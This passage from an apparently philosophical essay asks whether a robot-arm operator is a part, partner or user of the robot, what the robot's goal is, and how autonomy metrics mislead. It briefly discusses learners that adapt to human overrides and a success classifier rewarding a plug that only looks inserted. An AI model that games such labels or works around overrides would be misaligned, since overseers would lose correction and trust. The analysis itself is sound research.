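Watching how people treat the robot would not settle the question either. Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2022), in *When a Robot Comes to Life*, analysed 60 seconds of video of a family with a palm-sized toy robot. When the robot rolled up to a young man and spoke his name, he answered "yeah, hello". Within the same minute, the family also handled it as an object to test and inspect. Pelikan and colleagues hold that an object has agency only if the people involved demonstrably treat it as an agent. On that view, an operator could have a partner at step 20 and a piece of equipment at step 40. The view also implies that the frozen policy stops being an agent when it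 plugs in cables in an empty room, although nothing about the arm or its movements has changed.

### Using something that acts

The simplest form of the user view treats the arm as a tool, like a long screwdriver, even outside full teleoperation. This is less plausible when the policy lets go of a badly held connector and picks it up again, because a screwdriver can't correct a mistake by itself.

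Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that some robots act, but not independently. Nyholm ranks kinds of agency by what an agent can do. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket pursues a goal within a limited domain. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and a supervised one follows them under an authority who can stop it or take over. The highest-ranked agents understand criticism and can defend or change what they do. Nyholm places self-driving cars and military robots at the supervised level, and the USB arm roughly fits there while someone has a hand on the mouse.

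Nyholm describes the result as a collaboration in which humans "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the robot does. This puts the operator somewhere between a partner and a user, because the human and the robot work together but only the human is in charge.

*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) objects to the word "collaboration". Köhler grants that robots are supervised agents, using a test from the philosophers List and Pettit. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act when the two don't match. The program AlphaGo Zero passes, since it keeps track of the board, aims at a win and chooses moves accordingly. The USB policy arguably passes as well. But Köhler argues that being a supervised agent isn't enough for acting together, and that current systems lack the other capacities it requires. A robot can be both an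 agent and an instrument, just as a sheepdog still acts when a shepherd uses it.

That makes the user view much stronger, because it no longer depends on the claim that the policy does nothing. Its defenders still have to identify the user, who may not be the person holding the mouse. Suppose a company's software decides which robot arm needs help and assigns an operator to it. The operator has chosen neither the task nor the robot, and the company is using both the operator and the robot to plug in cables.

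### Why blame doesn't identify the agent

Whoever would have to answer for a broken motherboard is not necessarily the agent. After one of Google's test cars drove into a bus in February 2016, Google accepted part of the responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that May, killing the man in the car, Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". We cannot tell from either company's response whether the car, the person or the two together were driving.

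Agency and responsibility don't always go together. Small children and animals act without being morally responsible for what they do. Conversely, Nyholm points out that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does, even though the machine isn't an agent and its user didn't choose what it did.

Nyholm and Köhler both think that the robot acts and that humans are responsible for what it does, but they disagree about whether the human and the robot act together. The answer about blame therefore isn't enough to settle whether the operator is a partner.

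Some philosophers connect the two questions more closely. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) assumes that responsibility for an act lies with whoever or whatever performed it. A person with a gun can do things they couldn't do without one, so Hanson takes the acting subject to be the person and the gun together, and concludes that responsibility may belong to the combination. An obvious objection is that nobody punishes a gun. Hanson replies that courts decide guilt before choosing a penalty, and that some penalties do target the combination, as when a parent takes a toy away from a child who is misusing it. But Hanson's argument requires identifying the acting subject before assigning responsibility, so responsibility can't be used to identify the subject.

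Tomczyk considers the reverse inference, from whom we would punish to who acted. Suppose Otto commits a crime and remembers it only through his notebook. We would punish Otto, not Otto plus his notebook, which suggests that Otto alone was the agent. Tomczyk finds the case telling but admits that such practical difficulties can only motivate an argument against extended agency, not replace one.

### A colleague takes over halfway

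Suppose the operator leaves at step 60 of an attempt and a colleague takes over the mouse. The first operator frees jammed connectors by tilting them, while the colleague backs off and starts again.

If the operators are parts of an extended robot, that robot has had a part replaced. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who is physically identical to him but whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street, so the twin has a different belief and walks to a different place. Similarly, the extended robot is still one robot with the same arm and weights as at step 60, but it now deals with jams differently.

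That assumes the colleague becomes a part immediately. Tomczyk reports that the philosopher Kim Sterelny also requires the resource and its user to have adapted to each other. Otto's notebook meets this condition because it is in his own handwriting and his routines depend on it. A newcomer wouldn't meet it at first, so the extended robot would shrink to the bare robot at step 60 and grow again as the two got used to each other. This matters less in a plain takeover, where anyone can control the arm with the mouse, than in blended control, where the fit can be decisive. Reddy and colleagues' simulated pilot, for example, did far worse with copilots trained for other pilots.

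If the robot is instead part of the person, there are two extended people, and the arm belongs first to one and then to the other.

Treating the operator as a partner raises the question of who "we" refers to. In Bratman's account, each person's intention specifies who is included and lasts only as long as the other's does. The first operator's shared activity therefore ends at step 60 and the colleague's begins, unless both intended from the start that the shift team would do the job. Miller's definition fits the handover better because it allows the other person's contribution to come earlier or later. The two operators can then perform one joint action in sequence, with the robot as their instrument.

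The handover is easiest to describe on the user view, since one person stops using the arm and another starts. The description becomes awkward only if neither of them touches the mouse, because it is then hard to say what changed at step 60 other than who would have dealt with a jam.

### Sixteen robots and two operators

Suppose one policy runs on sixteen arms and two operators move between them as needed. At any moment, at least fourteen arms are working without anyone at the controls.

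Clark and Chalmers' conditions require an operator to be available when an arm needs one. Suppose each arm independently needs help 5 per cent of the time. When one of them gets stuck, the chance that at least two of the other fifteen are also stuck, so that both operators are busy, is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} - 15 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{14} \approx 0.17$$

Help is therefore missing about one time in six, even if the operators lose no time moving between arms. Clark and Chalmers give no threshold and accept that some cases have no definite answer. If one in six is tolerable, each operator is a part of all sixteen extended robots. This is consistent with their view, though it sounds strange, because they allow a waiter to hold a customer's beliefs about favourite meals, and presumably those of several customers at once.

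The sixteen arms share a policy but are still separate robots, because each runs its own copy. Even if they pool their recordings for retraining, what one arm did affects the others only through new weights, as a labeller's corrections do. While the arms are working, the shared policy gives them no influence on each other.

The two operators can easily be each other's partners. They both want the arms to keep running, they respond to each other's movements around the room, and they avoid going to the same jam. Whether the arms are partners too depends on which account of joint action we accept.

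The table counts every agent involved in each case, including the operators themselves.

| Relationship | Operator replaced halfway | Sixteen robots, two operators |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is part of an extended robot | 3: two people and a robot that contains each in turn | 18: two people and sixteen robots that share them |
| The robot is part of an extended person | 2: the arm extends each person in turn | 2: each person is extended by the arms they set going |
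| Partners, on Strasser and Wilby's account | 3: two people and a minimal partner | 18: two people and sixteen minimal partners |
| Partners, on Miller's account | 2: the robot is an instrument | 2: the robots are instruments |
| The operator uses a robot that acts (Köhler) | 3: two users and an instrument that acts | 18: two users and sixteen instruments that act |
| The operator uses a plain tool | 2: two users | 2: two users |

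The totals are either 3 and 18 or 2 and 2, and both pairs occur under all three answers. The number of agents depends on whether a robot counts as an agent in its own right. "Part", "partner" and "user" describe how those agents are arranged. Agents overlap if one is part of another, stand side by side if they are partners, and form a hierarchy if one uses the other. We could therefore know that there were exactly eighteen agents in the room without knowing how the operators were related to the arms.

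The whole operation might also be an agent. List and Pettit developed their test with groups in mind, and this group could pass it. It has a screen that shows which arms are stuck and a target for the number of cables per hour, and it acts to meet that target by sending an operator to a jam. Miller would object that the group has no intentions beyond those of its members. If the group does count as an agent, it survives a change of operator as a company survives a change of staff. An operator could then be part of the group, a partner to their colleague and a user of the arm in front of them during a single takeover.

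## Whose goal is it?

We can know how many agents are in the room, and which of them uses which, without knowing what the arm is aiming at when it plugs in a cable. The question is difficult partly because people use "the robot's goal" for four different things. In the USB task these mostly coincide, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

### Four things called the robot's goal

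| Meaning of "the robot's goal" | In the USB task | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator wants | A cable that works | Ask the operator |
| What the training objective rewards | An image that the classifier labels a success, as early as possible | Read the training program |
| What the policy steers towards | Perhaps the port, perhaps something that was always next to it | Move things and see what the arm follows |
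| What an observer finds it useful to ascribe | "It wants to plug the cable in" | See how well the description predicts the arm |

The training objective differs from what the operator wants even when the classifier makes no mistakes, because the discount also rewards speed. At the USB task's discount, success is worth about 0.55 after three seconds and 0.30 after six. A three-second method that works 60 per cent of the time would score $0.6 \times 0.55 = 0.33$, which beats a six-second method that never fails. Few operators would accept that trade if each failure could bend a pin. The USB policy succeeded in all 100 tests, so this trade-off may never have arisen. Still, the idea that a reward signal can capture any goal people have is an assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, and Abel and colleagues list it as one of the dogmas in "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning".

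A frozen policy receives no reward, so it can steer only by things it detects. It may be steering towards the port, but if engineers had bolted the motherboard in one place throughout training, a policy that steered towards a spot six centimetres from a certain screw would have earned exactly the same reward. We could tell the two policies apart by fitting a board with the port somewhere else and seeing where the arm went.

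The last meaning comes from Daniel Dennett, who held that we can predict a system in three ways. As Abel and colleagues summarise them, the physical stance is based on the system's physical properties, the design stance on how someone designed it to work, and the intentional stance on beliefs and desires. On the physical stance, we calculate the USB arm's next movement from masses and motor currents. On the design stance, we expect the arm to insert the plug because engineers trained it to. On the intentional stance, we say that the arm wants the plug in the port and sees the port to its left, so we predict that it will move left. The intentional stance requires very little information, so it helps a visitor much more than it helps an engineer who can compute each command from the policy's weights.

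Usefulness is a modest standard, though. A review of artificial life, *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, asks who could say when a system is "really" intentional if we can usefully analyse it as if it were. People also take the intentional stance readily. *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* cites studies in which people took it towards plain geometric shapes that seemed to propel themselves or break Newton's laws. A visitor's remark that the arm "wants" the port is therefore weak evidence about the policy. A long run of correct predictions would be better, though still limited, evidence.

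Whether the robot achieved its goal depends on which of the four meanings of "goal" we use. Suppose the connector comes to rest on the rim of the port, with the gap facing away from the side camera. The cable carries no data, so the operator doesn't have what they wanted. The classifier labels the attempt a success because the plug looks inserted in the camera image. The policy opens the gripper because the view from the wrist resembles the views at which it let go during practice. A visitor says that the arm thinks it has finished.

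### An arm that settles where nobody wants it

Blended control can produce movement that looks purposeful although nobody has the purpose. Suppose an arm slides along a straight rail, with a bin 10 centimetres to the right of centre and another 10 centimetres to the left. The policy steers towards the right-hand bin and the operator towards the left-hand one. Each commands a speed proportional to the distance still to go, with the same gain $k$, and the policy's weight is 0.7. If $x$ is the arm's position in centimetres, its speed is

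$$v = 0.7\,k(10 - x) + 0.3\,k(-10 - x) = k(4 - x)$$

The right-hand side is the same as the rule for a single controller whose target is +4. With $k$ at 1 per second, an arm released at the centre reaches +2.5 after one second and +3.8 after three. If someone knocks it to +7, it returns to +4. A visitor who sees only the arm will conclude that it wants to be at +4, and will be able to predict its movements perfectly on that basis. But there is no bin at +4, so anything the gripper drops there lands on the table.

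A recording of both commands shows that at +4 the policy is still commanding 6 centimetres per second to the right, while the operator is commanding 14 to the left. After weighting, each contributes 4.2, so the commands cancel and the arm stands still.

We can also find the two targets by changing one thing at a time. If the operator lets go and their command drops to zero, the arm moves on to +10. If the policy's command is zero, the arm goes to −10. If someone moves the right-hand bin to +20 and the policy follows it, the resting point shifts to $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 10 = 11$. A controller whose own goal was +4 would have stayed there in all three cases.

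The operator's behaviour can be just as misleading as the arm's. An operator who notices that the arm stops short will push harder. To hold the arm at −10, they have to cancel the policy's weighted command of $0.7 \times 20 = 14$ centimetres per second by commanding $14/0.3$, or about 47, centimetres per second to the left. Someone who saw only the mouse input, and assumed that the operator was still commanding a speed proportional to distance, would infer a target 47 centimetres beyond the bin.

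The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that systems become more agentive partly by having mechanisms that keep their representations consistent and give their behaviour unity of purpose. This is a reason to deny that the blended arm has a goal at +4. The arm's motion is unified, but nothing in the fixed blend detects or responds to the conflict between the two targets. The SAPS rule that weights the machine's command by how well it agrees with the operator's is a small step towards such a mechanism. Between the bins the two commands point in opposite directions, so under this rule the policy loses nearly all its influence and the arm stops within a millimetre of the operator's bin.

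### What watching leaves open

Many other arrangements would move the arm in the same way. With equal weights, targets at +20 and −12 also give $v = k(4 - x)$. Inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer a reward function from behaviour, has the same problem.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the rest, they needed extra preferences, such as a penalty favouring rewards that are zero in most states. For the USB arm, this would favour a single reward for the inserted plug over a series of small rewards along the way, although both could lead to the same movements. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell accepted that other rules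 of thumb might be equally useful.

Observing an agent in more varied conditions can remove some of the ambiguity about its goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random, so the probability of each action reflects how strongly they prefer it. They show that the reward can be recovered if we see such an agent pursue it under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. This works only under the assumption that we know how the agent turns its reward into behaviour.

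Without that assumption, the problem gets much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner $p$ contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely still has to find both $p$ and the reward function $R$. Any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

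Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any correct pair lets us compute the policy in one easy step, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward. A realistic account of what a person wants and how they fall short has to contain more than this, so it is longer.

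Preferring the simplest explanation of an operator's behavior can't even rule out the opposite goal. A planner that chooses the actions leading to the highest reward, with a reward of 1 for a plug in the port, produces the same movements as a planner that chooses the actions leading to the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for the plug. The second description is longer only by two minus signs. By this reasoning, an operator who plugs in a thousand cables might dislike plugged-in cables and always choose the worst actions for avoiding them.

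Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. Their main conclusion still holds, because choosing a language that makes the sensible pair shortest would be one way of making the extra assumptions they say we need. People make these assumptions about each other all the time, for instance that nobody fails so consistently.

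We can examine a robot's code as well as its behaviour. The HIL-SERL code pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated value, which rules out the idea that the policy aims to leave cables unplugged and keeps failing. The code also contains the reward, so nobody has to infer the training objective. But it doesn't show whether the policy steers by the port or by the screw, since either would have earned the same reward. The operator's wishes are the hardest to infer from recorded data, because there is no source code in which to look them up. A robot that infers its user's goal from joystick movements therefore depends on an accurate model of how people steer.

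### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

The screw, the bins and the new motherboard all suggest the same approach of changing something and seeing what else changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition based on this approach, in which an agent is a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects.

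"Discovering Agents" contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that is, by accident, exactly the right size to block a pipe. The firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with a probability of

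$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and choosing left with a probability of 0.3. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, these figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the new ice from repeated trials will start choosing left in order to go right.

Kenton and colleagues represent this by pairing every variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which specifies how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of its choice is its decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and records whether the decision rule responds. To find out what the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter breaks causal links between variables. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice,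 which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

This lets us separate the operator's wish from the training objective. Suppose someone replaces the side camera's picture with a photograph of an empty port. The classifier now outputs "failure" whatever the arm does. If the operator gives no corrections, the learning program has nothing left to adapt to, and whether the port is wide, narrow or missing makes no difference to it. The operator, who looks at the port itself, goes on adapting. So the operator wanted the plug in the port for its own sake, or nearly so, while for the learning program it was a means to the classifier's label.

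Surprisingly, a frozen policy is generally not an agent under this definition. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. By the same reasoning, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects. The trained policy can no longer change. They consider this result an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

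They also redraw Langlois and Everitt's model, in which a person can override the robot's decisions, and find that an optimal learner will generally adapt its decision rule to how the overrides work. Empirical Sarsa does this, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa don't. Those two could still count as agents because they adapt to other things, such as how the wheels respond.

Kenton and colleagues regard the other result as an error in their method. When a human and a robot pursue exactly the same reward, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. If the policy on the rail were still learning and had the right-hand bin as its reward, the procedure should find two agents, although a visitor would see only one arm heading for +4. If the human and the policy were both rewarded for the same bin, it would wrongly count them as one agent. The method therefore identifies separate goals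 more reliably than separate agents, and even the goals it identifies depend on which variables the modeller includes.

### Reversing the controls

Kenton and colleagues' heater example suggests a test for the USB arm. Neither they nor Luo and colleagues ran it, so this is a thought experiment that applies Kenton and colleagues' definition. Suppose a wiring fault reverses the arm's sideways movement, so that every command to go left moves it right. The fault affects commands from the 3D mouse and the policy equally.

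Suppose that before the fault, each of the policy's commands closed half of the remaining gap. A connector 2 millimetres from the port would be 1 millimetre away after one command and 0.5 after two. With the controls reversed, each command widens the gap by half. In less than half a second, the connector goes from 2 millimetres away to 3, then 4.5, 6.8 and 10.1. The frozen policy responds to each new position with a larger command towards the port, which moves the connector further away.

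The operator makes a few wrong pushes, notices, and starts pushing the other way. They may be clumsy for a while, but they are pursuing the same aim by a different method.

The learning loop can also adapt after retraining. The success classifier depends only on the result, so it works as before, and the operator's new corrections show the robot what to do. The obstacle is HIL-SERL's stored demonstrations and earlier corrections, in which a command to go left still moves the robot left. Engineers would probably have to delete those recordings and make new ones.

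The operator might be doing all of this adapting. To find out, we can hold the operator's responses fixed at what they were before the fault. This operator pushes left whenever the port is to the left, whatever happens next. A computer could do the same job by playing back old corrections matched to the camera image.

| System | Does it adapt to reversed controls? |
|---|---|
| Operator driving the arm | Yes, during the attempt |
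| Frozen policy | No |
| Imitation from a live operator | Yes, after retraining |
| Imitation with the operator's responses fixed | No |
| Success detector with the operator's responses fixed | Yes, after retraining, if the arm ever succeeds |

A program that only imitates, like HG-DAgger, now collects more examples of pushing left when the port is on the left. The policy already does that, so another thousand corrections would change nothing. A program that learns from a success detector can still learn that pushing right works, because the detector gives a reward when the plug goes in. Even the operator's mistaken corrections are useful to this program, because they accurately record what the arm does when someone pushes left, though they are bad examples to copy.

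The condition in the last row is serious because HIL-SERL made no progress without human help in Luo and colleagues' tests, and here the corrections would steer the robot the wrong way. Starting each attempt a few millimetres from the port would help. The table therefore shows what each arrangement could learn in principle, not how long learning would take.

A person's fixed response remains useful after the fault if it concerns results rather than actions. "Push left" was good advice only while the controls worked normally, but whether the plug is in doesn't depend on how the arm moved. The success labels that people give in RECAP would therefore still be correct after the fault. So would RLIF's penalties, if the operator takes over whenever the connector drifts away from the port. The penalties would mislead the program if the operator instead watched the policy's commands on a screen and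 took over whenever one pointed in what used to be the wrong direction.

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, then, an imitation loop is directed at a goal only because the operator is. With a success detector, the training process is still directed at a goal even when the operator's input is a fixed recording, and that goal is the detector's label.

This independence is useful until the label stops matching what people want. If the operator decides that the cable belongs in the neighbouring port, an imitation loop will follow their new corrections, but a loop with a success detector will keep training for the old port until somebody relabels the images.

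### Robots that adjust without retraining

The test may seem unfair because the frozen policy has no chance to detect the fault. A frozen policy with a memory could detect it. Suppose engineers train one on many arms, half of them with reversed controls. It could make a small movement, detect which way the connector goes and choose its next commands accordingly, without any change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues' qualifier "in general" allows for such cases, and recent robots make them less hypothetical.

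*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) connects a large vision-language model, GPT Astra, to a humanoid robot. The model chooses from a library of skills, such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer, rather than computing motor commands. It receives a report on how each skill went and can revise its next decision if one fails. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen and stored what it saw. When a person later said that they had forgotten their medicine, the robot used the stored images to find the right drawer, fetched the medicine and handed it over. *HomeBody* used no training data from that kitchen and trained no additional policy.

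*HumanCLAW* (2026) gives a formula for a similar arrangement:

$$\langle s_t, c_t \rangle = H(p, o_t, h_t)$$

Here $p$ is the instruction, $o_t$ is the camera image, and $h_t$ is a short written history of earlier decisions and their results. The model $H$ uses these to choose a skill $s_t$ and a numerical setting for it, $c_t$, and a separate program turns the choice into less than a second of movement. $H$ stays fixed during a task, but because $h_t$ changes, the robot can respond differently to the same image after a failed attempt.

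Whether this counts as adapting a policy depends on whether we treat the history as part of the situation or as part of the rule. The choice hardly matters for the reversed-controls test, which only checks whether the robot recovers. Recovery depends on where the fault is. If someone swapped the labels on two of HomeBody's skills, so that calling for the left hand moved the right, the model could learn this from the first failure and call for the other hand. If someone reversed the motors, the skills themselves would break, because their built-in retries and visual corrections presumably rely on the motors moving as commanded. Choosing a different skill wouldn't fix that. Huh and colleagues report neither test, so these are predictions from the design.

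Even so, HomeBody weakens the case for always assigning the goal to the training process. The people who trained GPT Astra did not have this medicine or this drawer in mind. During the errand, the robot adjusts its actions according to their results, and no training takes place. The four meanings of "goal" are also related differently here than in the USB task. The person tells the robot directly what they want, and the robot's movements closely follow that request, while the objective that shaped the model's weights is only distantly related to either.

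### Goals that someone else taught

Suppose a child takes up the piano because her parents praise her for practising, and thirty years later she still plays every evening. Her parents' wishes explain why she started playing, but the goal is now hers. The frozen USB policy also got its direction from other people, and it would keep plugging in cables if they all lost interest. The pianist's goal can be her own even though it came from someone else, so the policy's history is no reason to deny that it has a goal.

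This is a good objection to arguments based only on a goal's origin. But the pianist and the policy also differ in what they can do now. If someone rebuilt her piano with the low notes on the right, she would relearn her pieces without her parents' help, whereas the policy would need its training process again. On this view, a goal is her own because she can find new ways to reach it, and HomeBody has some of that ability within an errand.

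van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, ask for more. They distinguish systems that merely keep going by themselves from agents whose conduct is authentic, meaning that it relates back to what they, as individuals, have experienced and learned. An automated laboratory that designs its own experiments is self-driven, yet people still prescribe what it does and how. The USB policy is a mixed case. Two and a half hours of its own practice shaped how it moves, and another arm with other accidents would have learned slightly different habits. But people fixed what it practised for, and once the policy is frozen nothing that happens to it leaves a mark. HomeBody's stored images do affect its later choices, although the goals still arrive from outside.

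Another view assigns the goals to the trained system and treats training as a process that changes them. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes programs that learn a model of the world and plan with it. It pictures each as an agent with desires, together with "a little demon" that manipulates them. On this view, the classifier and the update rule change the goal but don't have it themselves. The comparison is loose because HIL-SERL doesn't plan with a model, but it shows that one can accept everything Kenton and colleagues say about how training adapts and still assign the goal to the policy.

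The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives the fullest argument for doing so in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), which starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird tries pecking at red pellets and finds them tasty. It learns to peck whenever its visual system registers red, partly because that state correlates with red pellets. Dretske counts this pecking as an action. Butlin objects that an image classifier passes the same test, since it learns to output "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pandas, yet nobody thinks it pursues a goal.

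According to Butlin, the classifier lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. Its training compares each answer with the correct one and ignores what the answer leads to. Reinforcement learning takes these consequences into account. Straightening the connector brings the USB policy no immediate reward, but the critic learns to rate it highly because insertions tend to follow. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent, and has goals, if it came to act as it does through learning that was sensitive to such consequences.

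This condition concerns a system's history, so freezing the weights doesn't change whether the system meets it. Butlin says explicitly that a system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after it has stopped learning, because its outputs still have the right kind of cause. Kenton and colleagues conclude the opposite because they ask what the system would do in changed circumstances. Both sides accept that the arm's policy won't adapt and that consequences shaped it, so they don't disagree about any fact concerning the arm.

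Butlin's condition also separates the methods by which robots learn from people. A policy trained by HG-DAgger fails it because the program only compares the robot's actions with the operator's, even though those actions, unlike an image classifier's answers, affect which situations the robot meets next. HIL-SERL and RLIF pass. RECAP probably passes too, because its labels depend on whether the robot made faster progress than expected over the following second.

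Suppose engineers record the HIL-SERL policy plugging in thousands of cables and train a second network to copy it, so that the two robot arms move identically. Butlin accepts the odd implication of his view that the original has a goal and the copy has none. An observer who takes the intentional stance will ascribe the same goal to both, and neither frozen policy counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test.

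Butlin's reason is that goals set standards for success and failure, and those standards come from a system's history. Hearts exist because they pumped blood in the past, so their function is to pump blood, and a heart that stops has failed by that standard. This argument is persuasive if we want to know whether a jammed connector is the arm's own failure, but the two arms' histories are irrelevant if we only want to predict what they will do next.

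Other proposals base agency on how the system works now. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment may reasonably be said to act for reasons, a richer kind of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as the essential property of any agent. HIL-SERL's critic does something like this during practice, because it rates actions that the arm hasn't taken, but the frozen policy doesn't look ahead when it moves the arm.

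Even if the frozen policy has a goal, Butlin's account may identify the wrong one. On that account, the system's actions answer to a standard of greater reward over an attempt. The USB policy's goal would then be the classifier's label, so a plug resting on the rim of the port would count as a success. But the pianist's parents trained her with praise, and she may have come to care about the music that always accompanied it rather than the praise itself. Butlin warns that the account isn't meant to capture what a person has in mind when acting, so the comparison doesn't refute it. But the comparison suggests that learning from reward could explain why the policy has a goal without determining whether that goal is the label, the port or a spot six centimetres from a screw.

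## What the robot does when the person is taken away

Removing the operator and leaving the arm unchanged is a simpler experiment than the reversed-controls test, which changes the arm while the operator stays in the room. Robot-learning papers often report the result of such an experiment as their main result, but it is easy to confuse with a count of how often an operator who was present happened not to step in.

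### Three measures

Two of the three measures appeared in the USB session. The intervention rate is the share of time steps under human control, and the autonomous success rate is the share of attempts that succeed without human intervention. The third, the supervised success rate, is the share of attempts that succeed while a person is free to take over.

Suppose an operator watches the USB arm make 100 attempts of 120 steps each, and the plug goes in every time. The operator doesn't intervene in 60 of the attempts and takes over for 12 steps in each of the other 40. The supervised success rate is 100 per cent, and the intervention rate is $40 \times 12 / (100 \times 120)$, or 4 per cent.

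We can't tell from either figure how many of these plugs the policy would have inserted alone. It did insert 60 without help. If every takeover saved an attempt that would have failed, the total is 60. If the operator was just impatient and the policy would have freed each connector a few seconds later, the total is 100. In general, the total is $60 + 40q$, where $q$ is the share of the other 40 attempts that the policy would have finished. We can't work out $q$ from the recording, because each takeover replaced the steps that would have revealed it. The low intervention rate doesn't help either, since a one-step nudge can decide an attempt and a long takeover can be unnecessary.

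The lower limit also depends on the operator. A more nervous operator might take over in 70 attempts, and the limit would drop to 30 per cent even though the policy was the same.

Only attempts in which nobody can help will show whether the robot can do the task alone. The supervisor can stay in the room with a hand on the emergency stop to protect the motherboard, as long as every stop counts as a failure. However, a nervous supervisor will stop some attempts that would have succeeded.

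Papers define the intervention rate in different ways. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, calculate the share of steps a person controls in each attempt, then average those shares. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, divide the number of steps a person controls across all attempts by the total number of steps. If a person controls 20 steps of a 200-step attempt and 25 steps of a 50-step attempt, the first method gives 30 per cent and the second gives 18 per cent.

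### The same name during training and afterwards

ReF-HIL is a method for learning faster from an operator's help. It first learns a separate value estimate, mainly from human successes, and penalises the main critic for rating a human-like action below that estimate. It also penalises up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover. The policy can then search for better actions within a range similar to what people did, and training pushes it back towards the human action if it leaves that range.

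Luo, Wang and colleagues trained a robot arm on five tasks, each starting from 20 demonstrations. They tested each final policy in three batches of 20 attempts without human intervention. The policies succeeded in every attempt at pushing a block into place and at unscrewing a bottle cap. They succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts at fitting a gear and at routing a two-branched cable, and in 91.7 per cent of attempts at picking up a plug and inserting it into a power strip.

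HIL-SERL, given the same demonstrations, never completed the plug or cable task and succeeded at most 16.7 per cent of the time on the others. It reached 100 per cent on the tasks in its original paper, so the set-up and the amount of practice probably explain much of the difference. The three batches also all test the same trained policy, so they are weak evidence of how a second training run would turn out.

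Luo, Wang and colleagues also use "autonomous success rate" for their training curves, but there it is only a lower limit on the policy's unaided success rate, because an attempt with a takeover can't count as a success even if the policy would have succeeded alone. One variant of the method, which kept imitating the human action throughout, had reached 45 per cent on the cable task after about 70 minutes, while people controlled 11.3 per cent of the steps. As with the 60 in the example, the policy might have done better alone. The full method had reached 90 per cent with no interventions, so the lower limit and the unaided rate were the same, and the separate test gave a similar result.

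### Reading a 95 per cent average

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on eight tasks with a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. Four of the tasks were grocery jobs such as restocking a freezer. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each. The policy started from about 650 hours of recordings, roughly half of them human demonstrations. The robots then practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, and operators stepped in when they judged that a robot needed correcting. The average score rose to 0.95, from 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations.

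The published protocol doesn't specify whether anyone could step in during the evaluation. On the long tasks, evaluators gave each step 1 point for "fully autonomous success", half a point for a small imperfection or a single retry, and nothing for failure after several tries. There is no score for a step completed with help, which suggests that nobody helped. For the grocery tasks, the robot had to follow the instruction and finish in time, and the rule doesn't mention help. The 0.95 was probably achieved without help.

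The average also combines two different measures. The grocery tasks' 0.99 is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the long tasks' 0.91 is an average score per step. The average therefore doesn't show how often the robots finished a long task. If every lost point came from a retry or a small imperfection, they could have finished every drink and every shoebox. If instead each step failed outright 9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only $0.91^8$, or 47 per cent, of eight-step attempts would have no failed step.

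### Ninety-six robots and no new corrections

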